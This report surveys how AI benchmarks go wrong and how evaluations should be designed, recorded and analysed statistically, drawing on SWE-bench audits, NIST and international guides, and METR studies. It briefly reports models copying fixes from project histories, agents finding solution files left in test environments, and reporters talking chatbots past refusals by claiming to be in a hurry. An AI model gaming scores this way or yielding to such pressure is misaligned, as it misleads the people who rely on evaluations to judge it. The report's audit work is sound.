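Analyzing correlations will not reliably reveal a broken scoring program. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) looked for such faults in benchmarks for AI agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps, in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. Their Agentic Benchmark Checklist is based on two conditions, task validity and outcome validity. Task validity means that an agent can complete a task if and only if the agent has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means that the scoring program reports success if and only if the agent has completed the task.

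They applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven had problems with outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in how they reported results. Some of the faults were large:

- τ-bench includes airline requests that an agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. An agent that returned empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o.
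- An agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of programming jobs, without completing any of them.
- KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points because its automatically generated test inputs missed too many cases.
- WebArena, a test of using websites, overstated performance by 5.2% because of faults in how it matched answers to the key.

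Benchmark makers can use the checklist to look for these failures. It covers whether the agent can access the correct answers, whether it could pass by guessing or by listing every possible answer, and whether anyone has proved the tasks are solvable by writing a program that solves them. When Zhu and colleagues used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, they reduced its overestimate of performance by 33 percentage points. Running an agent that does nothing takes very little effort, so there seems little reason for a TEVV record to omit its score.

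### How SWE-bench Verified lost its value

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can fix real software problems. Each task comes from one of 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model receives a description of a problem and the code as it stood before a human fixed it. A scoring program then runs two sets of tests, both hidden from the model, on the model's version of the code. The first set should pass only if the problem is fixed, and the second checks that everything else still works.

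Some of the original SWE-bench tasks were impossible, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them. Three engineers examined each task independently, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. AI developers soon quoted their models' scores on it in most major releases.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution need not have. For example, one set of tests imported a function called "get_annotation", but that name was not in the problem description, so a correct solution that used a different name failed. In another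 18.8%, the tests checked for work that was not in the description. For example, one description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that fixed three faults.

The 59.4% applies to the tasks that OpenAI audited, which it chose because they were hard. The audit did not cover the other 362. The flawed tasks number about 82, or 16% of the full benchmark, which is still well above the 5–10% that Epoch AI, a research organisation, had estimated earlier. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. If all 82 tasks were unsolvable from the description alone, a model working only from the descriptions could score at most about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which would have left little room to measure real improvement.

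OpenAI's other reason was contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and for one of them its reasoning mentioned a parameter that the project added in a later release. OpenAI then used another model to test whether GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had memorized parts of the benchmark. All three could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem description, for some tasks.

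OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks. Within eight months, the top score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too, and reports in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks are broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher found 200 broken tasks, while human engineers found 249. Some tests were too strict, and others were so lax that incomplete fixes could pass. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. A separate audit, described on the forum page *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimated that 15–24% of the tasks are unsolvable. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

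Both benchmarks inherited a problem from their source. Programmers write tests to check one particular change, often after a long discussion with colleagues, not to recognise every correct solution to a short description.

### Would a maintainer accept the change?

Even if the tests were perfect, a passing score would show only that the code behaves correctly, though many readers take it to mean that the model can do a programmer's work. The maintainers of an open-source project, who decide whether to accept ("merge") a proposed change, also care whether the code is readable and follows the project's conventions.

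The evaluation organisation METR measured the difference in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Four maintainers from three of the 12 projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, of which 265 had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. They also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had accepted years before. They didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, so METR used that figure as the baseline. A model whose changes they accepted 34% of the time would get an adjusted score of 34/68 = 50%.

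Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. The models' average score was 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged the changes than when automated tests did (standard error 2.7). Some rejected changes were faulty only in style, but others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the problem.

METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. The models had one attempt each and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would usually revise a change after review. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, and later models may do better. The maintainers also worked without the automated checks they normally use.

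One of METR's smaller results seems to contradict OpenAI's audit, but both can be right. In METR's study, maintainers looked at 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid fix. METR asked whether the tests had wrongly rejected a particular change, while OpenAI asked whether the tests could reject some correct change, and looked only at tasks that a strong model kept failing. Tests can be too strict on the hardest tasks and too lenient on the rest, and a single percentage doesn't show either error.

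### How FrontierCode scores mergeability

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark around the maintainer's decision. The first version had 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). The projects' maintainers wrote the tasks and spent more than 40 hours on each.

For every task, the maintainer lists what an acceptable change must do and marks some items as "blockers", meaning that failing them would stop a merge. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise its score is a weighted total of the items it satisfies. Ordinary tests check whether the code works. The benchmark also runs the model's own tests on the old, broken code, where they should fail, and checks whether the model changed files unnecessarily. An LLM judges readability and style. To avoid the naming problem in SWE-bench, another LLM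 can adapt the tests to the names the model chose. Task authors also test the scoring by trying to write a bad solution that passes and a good one that fails.

One task shows how far this construct is from correctness. The model had to send all of a program's warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The output was identical, but a later change to the function could have split the message, and the maintainer had made this a blocker. The instructions did not say how to handle long warnings. OpenAI criticized SWE-bench tests for enforcing unstated details, and FrontierCode does something similar on purpose. Whether that is a fault depends on the construct, because guessing a maintainer's preferences is part of writing code that the maintainer will accept but is irrelevant to solving the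 stated problem. Another maintainer might also have set different criteria, since METR's maintainers turned down nearly a third of changes that their own projects had merged.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, keeps the scoring rule but draws on more projects and adds security fixes and performance improvements. Compared with version 1.1, the reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines on average. Cognition published scores on both versions for six models:

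| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

SWE-2 fell from third place to last, which harder tasks don't explain, since they would lower every score. The model's training may have suited the older tasks particularly well, or it may be weaker at large changes. SWE-2 is Cognition's own model, and Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) opens with its score on version 1.1. A buyer who read only that "SWE-2 scores 50% on FrontierCode" would be misled, so a record needs to name the version.

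Lu and colleagues say that FrontierCode makes 81% fewer errors than its rivals, but they describe this in one place as a reduction in wrongly accepted solutions compared with SWE-Bench Pro and in another as a reduction in all scoring errors. Outsiders cannot easily check which is right because Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination. This also prevents the kind of public audit that exposed flaws in SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI rates the benchmark "Not enough info" on its *FrontierCode 1.1* page.

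## How should an evaluation be designed, and what must be written down about it?

Even a sound benchmark can produce a misleading score if testers choose prompts, settings, a grader or a comparison poorly. Two recent guides cover these choices in roughly the order testers make them. The first is NIST AI 800-2, a draft that NIST released in January 2026 and opened for comment until 31 March (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). Its practices 1.1 and 1.2 cover objectives and the choice of benchmark, 2.1 to 2.4 cover running the test, and 3.1 to 3.3 cover analysis, sharing data and wording claims.

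The second guide is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, written by government institutes from nine countries and the European Union. They completed it in July 2026, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). The guide is for outside evaluators who run existing tests. It builds on NIST's work, which it still cites as an initial public draft. It doesn't cover how to interpret results, so NIST's draft is more useful for that stage.

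### The objective and the claim

The record should begin with the decision the result will inform. Suppose two message sorters process the hospital's 5,000 messages, of which 100 are urgent. Sorter A flags 300 messages and catches 91 of the urgent ones. Sorter B flags 1,500 and catches 97. B has higher recall (the share of urgent messages flagged), at 97% against 91%, but A has higher precision (the share of flagged messages that are urgent), at 30% against 6%. Which is better depends on whether the nurses can read 1,500 messages in time, and the hospital should work that out before it picks a metric. The Network gives a similar example from hiring, where one firm fears missing strong candidates and another mainly wants to filter out weak ones.

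An objective can also leave out the harm that matters most. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), a US civil rights group, tried out NIST's draft guidance by testing whether language models steer home buyers by race when they recommend houses. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) concludes that the highest-stakes decisions come at this first stage, because a well-run evaluation can still miss discrimination if nobody made it part of the objective. NFHA wants legal and compliance staff involved as well as engineers. The record could list who took part.

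The claim comes next, and it should be specific enough for the result to refute. For example, it could be "On written messages from adult patients at these clinics, the sorter misses no larger a share of urgent messages than the nurses do." "The sorter is accurate" would be too vague. The claim should also state how much human checking the hospital assumes. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist a person who checks its work but not to act alone.

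### What to compare the score with

A baseline can mislead as easily as a score can, so the Network says baselines should be statistically robust too. Many are not, because hiring skilled people to sit a long test is expensive and testers tend to hire only a few.

Human baselines can vary considerably on the same test, as they do on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. *GPQA* (Rein et al., 2023) reported that experts scored about 81%. But Rein and colleagues had selected the questions largely because the experts who checked them answered correctly, which raises the experts' score. When OpenAI recruited experts with PhDs in 2024, they scored about 70%. A model that scored 75% would therefore be below the first baseline but above the second.

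A human baseline can also be too low if the people tested are tired, unpaid, working outside their field or without their usual tools. A model then appears to beat people who would have done much better under their normal working conditions. For the sorter, nurses who label archived messages in a quiet room will probably miss fewer than nurses on a busy night shift. The hospital should choose the condition that matches its claim. It should record how many people it tested, how it recruited and paid them, how long they had, what they could look up, and whether it scored their answers by the same rule as the model's.

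Testers should measure the human baseline rather than assume it is perfect. For example, METR's study of AI-written code measured how often maintainers accepted human fixes.

### Choosing the benchmark

Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that NIST wants evaluators to document what each benchmark measures and whether it measures the target directly or by proxy. Benchmarks work best for tasks that are structured, verifiable and stable over time, and less well for tasks that are subjective, change over time or have a person in the loop.

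The Network recommends reading test items by hand, which takes little effort and would have caught several faults in SWE-bench Verified. Evaluators should also check whether the difficulty suits the purpose. If every candidate model scores between 95% and 97%, the benchmark is "saturated" and won't help a buyer choose between them. Diverse items are better than many near-copies, because a quirk shared by the near-copies can affect the whole score.

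Once a team decides to automate the scoring, it will lean towards testing abilities that a machine can score, and this shift is easy to miss. The hospital might set out to learn whether the sorter's explanations help nurses, then end up measuring whether each explanation mentions a symptom. The Network therefore treats the decision to automate as a separate design step. A record should give the reason for automating and list the benchmarks that the team considered and rejected.

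### Protocol settings and the route of access

The evaluation protocol is the full procedure of the test. Two teams can run the same model on the same items and get different scores because their protocols differ, usually in settings that never make it into the headline. These are some of the settings that the Network and NIST single out, with what a record should contain:

| Setting | How it can change the score | What to record |
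|---|---|---|
| Temperature (how much randomness goes into the choice of words) | Answers vary between runs, even at zero, partly because of how the provider batches requests. | The value, and the number of runs per item |
| Reasoning effort | More effort usually raises scores and costs, especially in advanced mathematics. | The level, and the cost per item |
| Provider | Companies serving the same model may use lower numerical precision or allow shorter inputs. | The provider, the model version and the date |
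| Safeguards | A refusal can look like a lack of ability. | Whether they were on, and any attempts to bypass them |
| Internet access | The model may find the answers online. | Which sites and tools it could reach |
| Attempts per item | Several attempts give more chances to succeed. | The number, and the rule for combining them |

The rule for combining attempts can matter more than the choice of model. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. Its average score is 30%. Under "pass@5", which counts the task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds, its score is

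1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵ ≈ 83%.

If the rule requires at least three of the five attempts to succeed, the score drops to about 16%. Pass@5 makes sense for a programmer who can test each attempt and keep the one that works. The hospital has no such check, so it should use the average or a stricter measure.

Average scores also don't show whether a system fails on the same tasks each time. The Princeton researchers ran each task five times in a study of 14 models. They note that two agents can have the same accuracy even though one fails on a fixed set of tasks and the other fails on different tasks each run. A hospital could route a known set of difficult messages to nurses, but it couldn't do that if the failures were unpredictable.

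Another setting is how testers reached the model, which is so basic that they may forget to mention it. A company usually sells access through a developer interface (API), which lets outside programs send requests to the model, and also offers a public product such as a website or app. The public product may add default instructions, a search tool and extra safeguards. A test through the API may therefore examine a different system from the one most people use, even if the model is the same.

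Before the US midterm elections in November 2026, NPR reported on a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises the results. In October, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. Claude gave a wrong or outdated answer one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten.

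Anthropic, which makes Claude, replied that the researchers had done part of the work through an API, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit said that it had compared Claude's API and web answers separately and found them comparable. If so, the objection doesn't explain much of the error rate. But the comparison was internal, and outsiders would need its questions, dates and answers to judge how close the two sets of answers were. Bot Mutiny also reports that Anthropic had recently changed the default instructions on its website to improve answers to requests for voting advice. A record that gave only the model's name would therefore leave out the date and whether the test used the API or the website, both of which might matter.

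### The same prompt, or the best prompt for each model?

Models respond differently to the same wording, so a prompt written for one may suit another badly, even though fair comparison seems to require giving every model the same prompt. The Network resolves part of this conflict by separating how models generate answers from how testers score them. Testers should always score every model the same way, but how far they should standardise the prompts depends on what they want to learn.

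Two models might score 72% and 65% with the hospital's existing prompt, then 74% and 81% after an engineer spends a week adapting the prompt to each. The scores with the existing prompt show which model the hospital should switch to if it changes nothing else, while the scores with the adapted prompts show which model could do the job best with further work. A hospital without an engineer should therefore buy the first model, and one whose supplier will tune the prompt should buy the second. Someone assessing whether a model could help with cyberattacks also needs scores from tuned prompts, because attackers can tune theirs.

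Tuning can matter a great deal for agents, which depend on a scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it in a loop. CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of published research from the original code and data. *CORE-Bench is solved* (Kapoor, 2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with the benchmark's standard scaffold and 78% with Claude Code, a scaffold made by the model's developer. Small changes in wording can also matter. The Princeton researchers found that agents often cope with real technical faults, such as a service that times out, but fail when someone rephrases an instruction without changing its meaning.

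Elicitation, the work of bringing out a model's best performance, can introduce errors. A developer may spend weeks on its own model but run a competitor's on default settings. Testers can also overfit. If 20 prompts are equally good, each gives the model a 70% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, and the results vary independently, the best of the 20 will score about 78% by luck. A tester who reports that score will credit the prompt with an improvement that doesn't exist.

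To prevent this, the Network suggests splitting the items into three separate sets. Testers explore freely on two to five items, tune their prompts and settings on 70–80%, and use the remaining 20–30% once, for the final result. These proportions are only a starting point. A benchmark with 200 items would leave just 40 to 60 for the final test, while a very large one doesn't need most of its items for tuning.

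The record should list each change, including those the testers discarded, with the reason for it and its effect. It should also state how much effort each model received, in hours or number of prompts tried. Where resources allow, reporting both the default and tuned scores avoids most disputes about tuning.

People can end up arguing about different questions when nobody has said which one a test is meant to answer. For example, NPR posed as three different voters and asked five chatbots for voting recommendations in New York races. All five declined at first. NPR then said that the user was "in a hurry", and after two or three prompts four of the five gave at least some of the voters a list of candidates. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI objected that the experiment "intentionally seeks to elicit a particular response" and does not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. That objection is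 fair if the claim is about how often voters receive such lists, but it doesn't refute NPR's finding that a little pressure can get around the refusals.

### Checking an automated grader

A program can grade multiple-choice answers reliably, but free text usually needs human graders or another language model. An AI judge is cheap and isn't affected by fatigue, but it makes systematic errors that a large sample won't average out. The Network says testers should validate an AI judge's grades against human judgements on a representative sample.

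Suppose the sorter writes a one-line reason for each label, and an AI judge decides whether the reason fits the message. It approves 1,680 of 2,000 reasons (84%). Doctors then grade 200 of them, chosen at random, without seeing the judge's verdicts:

| | Doctors approve | Doctors reject |
|---|---|---|
| Judge approves | 145 | 23 |
| Judge rejects | 5 | 27 |

The judge and the doctors agree on 172 of the 200 reasons, or 86%. A judge that approved everything would still have agreed with the doctors 75% of the time, because they approved 150 of the 200. The agreement figure also hides that this judge is poor at finding bad reasons. It approved 23 of the 50 that the doctors rejected.

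The hospital can still use the judge to estimate the overall approval rate. On the sample, the judge approved 84% and the doctors 75%, so the judge was 9 percentage points too generous. The corrected estimate is

84% + (75% − 84%) = 75%.

This is the simplest form of prediction-powered inference, a technique that the Network recommends considering. It combines many machine grades with a few human ones, which cost more. Here the judge's rate on the full set equals its rate on the sample, so the corrected estimate equals the doctors' figure. Usually the two rates differ, and the full set then adds information.

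When an AI judge compares two models, whether its scoring is equally lenient for both matters more than how lenient it is. If it scores both models 9 points too high, the gap between them stays the same, but if it scores one model higher for its style, the ranking may be wrong. The testers should therefore check the judge's scores against human grades separately for each model. They should also report how often the human graders agree with each other, because this limits how often the judge can agree with all of them. For example, if two doctors disagree on 7% of cases, an AI judge can agree with both on at most 93%.

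Grading by a fixed answer key also needs checking. CORE-Bench sometimes marked a correct number wrong because the agent had rounded it, and after Kapoor corrected errors in the grading, Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 78% to 95%. The Princeton researchers found that faulty answer keys in τ-bench especially distorted measures of how well an agent's confidence reflects whether it is right, because a confident, correct agent looks overconfident when the key is wrong. When they removed the items with known grading errors, these measures improved for almost every agent.

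The record should name the judge's exact version and include its instructions, its verdicts and the comparison with human grades. It should say what happens if the judge becomes unavailable. NFHA found that relying on another company's model as a judge was a significant operational problem, because the company may withdraw it and break the whole evaluation. A hospital that wants to compare next year's sorter with this year's should keep this year's answers, so that a replacement judge can grade both sets.

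### Small runs, logs and bugs

Before paying for a full run, testers should try a few items and read what the model wrote. A low average score can come from a model that misunderstood the format, refused to answer or received a broken prompt. NFHA found failures in its prompt template only by manually checking its raw data, because the automated scoring had missed them.

The machines that run an evaluation can also cause errors. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), Anthropic reports that the score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, was 6 percentage points higher with the loosest limits on computing resources such as memory than with the tightest. That difference is larger than many of the gaps between models on leaderboards. The Network also warns that a provider may serve a degraded version of a model, and suggests comparing early results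 with the developer's published scores.

That comparison is useful, but it can bias the result. Testers are more likely to look for a bug when a score is disappointing than when it is pleasing, so bugs that raise scores are more likely to remain. Reading a fixed number of both successful and failed transcripts for every model is a sensible precaution. Some successes will turn out to come from cheating, such as finding a solution file left in the test environment.

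The Network asks evaluators to keep full logs of the model and the judge, record the version of the evaluation code, and label each run as debugging, tuning or final. The record should list the bugs testers found and the parts of the test they reran. Without the labels, a reader can't tell whether the published score came from the planned final run or from the best of several.

### The analysis plan

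Testers should decide how to calculate the result before they see it. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, gets 200 wrong and refuses 100. Its accuracy is 70% if refusals count as errors and 78% if the testers leave them out. Either method could be right, so the plan should say which one the testers will use. For example, a hospital might count a refusal as an error if a nurse then had to read the message the model refused to process.

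The plan should also specify whether the score describes only these items or similar questions in general. This distinction affects the size of the error bars, and NIST develops it in a statistical companion, NIST AI 800-3. For risky uses, an average may be the wrong summary. The Princeton researchers recommend also reporting the worst outcomes and the severity of failures, because otherwise returning an answer in the wrong format and deleting a company's database would each count as one error. The Network regards preregistration (fixing the plan before collecting data) as best practice.

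NIST's last practice, as Smith summarises it, is for testers to qualify the claim they publish and keep it within the benchmark's scope. If the hospital planned to test adult patients' messages, the published conclusion should still say "adult patients".

### Experiments on people

A benchmark tests a system by itself, but many claims are about what people can do with the system. The hospital may care less about the sorter's accuracy than about whether nurses reach urgent patients sooner when they use it. A very accurate sorter might not help if nurses ignore its labels, and a mediocre one might do harm if they trust it too much.

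Measuring an AI system's effect on outcomes takes a controlled experiment, in which some people or tasks get the system and others don't. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in every other respect, so a difference in outcomes that is too large to be chance is an effect of the system. An "uplift study" is an experiment that measures how much AI improves people's performance compared with the tools they already have, such as internet search. These studies cost much more than benchmarks and take longer, and the systems may have changed by the time the results appear. Guidance is still at an early stage. NIST released a first draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on 24 November and is taking comments until 22 February.

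*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes an experiment that METR ran between February and June 2025. METR recruited 16 experienced developers who had contributed to their open-source projects for an average of five years. They supplied 246 tasks from those projects, such as fixing bugs and adding features, which took about two hours each on average. For each task, the developer first estimated how long it would take with and without AI. METR then decided at random whether the developer could use AI on it. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid the developers $150 an hour, and they recorded their screens.

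METR randomised tasks instead of people, so each developer worked under both conditions and differences in skill between developers mattered less. It also adjusted for how long the developer had expected each task to take.

| Who estimated the effect of AI | Change in time per task |
|---|---|
| Economists, forecasting | 39% less |
| Machine learning experts, forecasting | 38% less |
| The developers, before the study | 24% less |
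| The developers, after the study | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The size of the slowdown was quite uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% more time. The more lasting finding is that the developers misjudged their own speed. They had just done the tasks and still believed that AI had sped them up, so a survey would have shown a speedup instead of a slowdown.

The result is also compatible with the high benchmark scores of the time. Benchmark tasks come with self-contained descriptions and automated tests, while these developers worked on large projects they knew very well, which had unwritten quality standards. METR's finding applied to experts working on familiar code with the tools of early 2025, which are now far out of date.

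METR began a larger study in August 2025 and explained in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) why the old design no longer worked. Developers from the first study now took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and newly recruited developers took an estimated 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). METR considered these figures unreliable and thought the true speed-up was probably larger.

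The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to join, and between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. Those were probably the tasks on which AI helped most, so the experiment would have understated its effect. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which may have changed who took part. Random assignment can't correct for any of this, because it only balances the tasks developers submit. A record of such an experiment therefore needs to include who declined and which tasks never entered the study.

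Measuring time had also become harder because some developers had started running several AI agents at once. When someone starts an agent on one task and works on another while waiting, it is not obvious how much time to count for each.

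## How certain is a score?

Even in a well-designed test, the score depends partly on which items the testers happened to use and how the system happened to answer on that run. Statistical methods can estimate the size of both effects, but Bean and colleagues found that few benchmark papers report such estimates.

### The error bar on one score

Suppose a system would answer a share *p* of all possible items correctly, and testers draw *n* of those items at random. The standard error, roughly the typical distance between the score on such a sample and *p*, is

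SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

Nobody knows *p*, so testers use the observed score in its place. For a score of 80% on GPQA Diamond's 198 questions, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/198) ≈ 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points. By the central limit theorem, averages of many independent results approximately follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve, which has 95% of its area within 1.96 standard errors of the centre. The 95% confidence interval is therefore 80% plus or minus 5.6 points, or about 74% to 86%. If testers drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain *p*.

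A model that scored 75% on GPQA Diamond would have a confidence interval of about 69% to 81%, which covers almost the whole gap between the benchmark's two human baselines. The width of the interval is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends printing the standard error and the number of questions beside every score.

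### How many items a comparison needs

A buyer usually wants to know which of two systems is better. If testers give each system a separate sample of items, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √(SE₁² + SE₂²), which is larger than either system's own standard error.

To plan the test, they also need to decide how often they can accept being wrong. By convention, they allow a 5% chance of declaring a difference when there is none, and ask for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of a given size *δ*. Each system then needs

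*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / *δ*²

items, where 1.96 comes from the 5% and 0.84 from the 80%. For two systems 3 points apart near 80%, this is 2.8² × 0.32/0.03², or about 2,800 items each. A 1-point difference would take nine times as many. With 198 items each, the smallest difference the testers could reliably detect is about 11 points.

Testing both systems on the same items reduces these numbers, because an unusually hard set of items lowers both scores. If *r* is the correlation between the two systems' results on an item, the variance of the difference is multiplied by 1 − *r*. With *r* = 0.5, the testers need about 1,400 items in total. At this level of accuracy, *r* = 0.5 means that one system is right and the other wrong on about 16% of items, compared with 32% if their results were unrelated.

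A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on many benchmarks the variance of the paired difference was close to *p*(1 − *p*), which is what *r* = 0.5 gives. But outsiders can do a paired analysis only if the testers publish results for each item, not just the two headline scores.

### Items that come in groups

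The formulas so far assume independent items. Many benchmarks instead ask several questions about one passage, or take many tasks from one software project. If each group has *m* items, the variance grows by the design effect,

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

where *ρ* measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Suppose the hospital tests 2,800 messages, ten from each of 280 patients, and *ρ* is 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the 2,800 messages are worth only 1,000 independent ones. To get the precision of 2,800 independent messages, the hospital would need about 7,800. In a paired comparison, the relevant *ρ* is that of the differences between the systems, which can be smaller.

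Miller calculated the effect for Anthropic models on real benchmarks. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correct standard error was three times the simple one. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 10% larger.

In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested how well the design effect predicts real variation. GSM-Symbolic uses templates to make many variants of each school mathematics problem. When Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 templates, a small model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points from draw to draw. With ten problems from each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. The simple 95% interval stayed about as wide as before, so it contained the right value only 51% of the time.

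Here *ρ* was 0.74, so doubling the number of variants per template from five to ten would have reduced the standard deviation by only about 2%. Tasks from the same project in SWE-bench Verified were much less alike, with a typical *ρ* of 0.034. Even so, 40 tasks from two projects gave only about as much precision as 26 tasks drawn at random from the whole benchmark.

A test with few groups can't estimate this effect well from its own data, and one with a single group can't do it at all. Qiu instead takes *ρ* from earlier results. On SWE-bench Verified, three earlier submissions predicted the spread of a typical new one nearly as well as ten did, though *ρ* varied considerably between systems.

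### More runs or more items?

A system may answer the same item correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Averaging *K* runs per item reduces this source of variation but not the variation that comes from the choice of items:

variance of the score = (*V*ᵢₜₑₘₛ + *V*ᵣᵤₙₛ/*K*)/*n*.

*V*ᵢₜₑₘₛ is how much the system's chance of success varies from item to item, and *V*ᵣᵤₙₛ is the average variance between runs on the same item. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out that testers who run each item once cannot separate the two.

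Miller gives an example in which the items' chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Running each item twice instead of once reduces the variance of the average score by a third, and running it four times reduces it by half, but no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds. Miller warns against treating five answers to each of 198 questions as 990 independent results. Miller also warns against lowering the temperature to get steadier answers. In one example, temperature zero makes every item a certain success or failure. This removes the variation between runs but triples the variation between items, which repeated runs can't reduce.

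Wang found that variation between runs is usually the larger source of noise in paired comparisons, so extra runs are most useful there. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the scores of two typical models must differ by about 11 points for a significant result if testers ignore the pairing and run each problem once. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and averaging over runs as well reduces it to between 2 and 4.

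Some developers report only the spread between repeated runs on the same questions, which leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of questions. With this method, a system that always gives the same answers would have an error bar of zero, even on a ten-question test.

### Accuracy on the benchmark and accuracy beyond it

Whether the choice of items should count depends on the claim. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, the February report that NIST numbers AI 800-3. Benchmark accuracy is performance on this fixed set of items. Generalised accuracy is performance on all potential items similar to them. The same average can estimate both, but the intervals differ. For 198 items and a score of 80%, with invented variances of 0.12 between items and 0.04 between runs, they would be:

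| Runs per item | 95% interval for benchmark accuracy | 95% interval for generalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±2.8 points | ±5.6 points |
| 5 | ±1.2 points | ±5.0 points |
| 20 | ±0.6 points | ±4.9 points |

Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is enough when only the benchmark's own items matter, as in a driving theory test with a published list of questions. The hospital needs generalised accuracy because next month's messages will be new.

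### The mixed model, term by term

To estimate generalised accuracy more precisely, Keller and colleagues recommend considering a generalised linear mixed model (GLMM), a statistical technique long used in other fields. A basic GLMM for benchmark results is

log[*pᵢⱼ*/(1 − *pᵢⱼ*)] = *θⱼ* + *uᵢ*, with *uᵢ* ~ N(0, *σ*²).

- *pᵢⱼ* is the probability that system *j* answers item *i* correctly on one run. Each observed result, right or wrong, is like one toss of a coin with that probability.
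- The left side is the log-odds, which can take any value, whereas a probability must stay between 0 and 1. A probability of 80% has log-odds of log 4 ≈ 1.39.
- *θⱼ* is the ability of system *j*. It is a "fixed effect", a separate number that the analyst estimates for each system.
- *uᵢ* is how easy item *i* is. It is a "random effect", which means that the model treats the items as draws from a larger population.
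- *σ* is how much easiness varies in that population, which the model assumes follows a normal curve.

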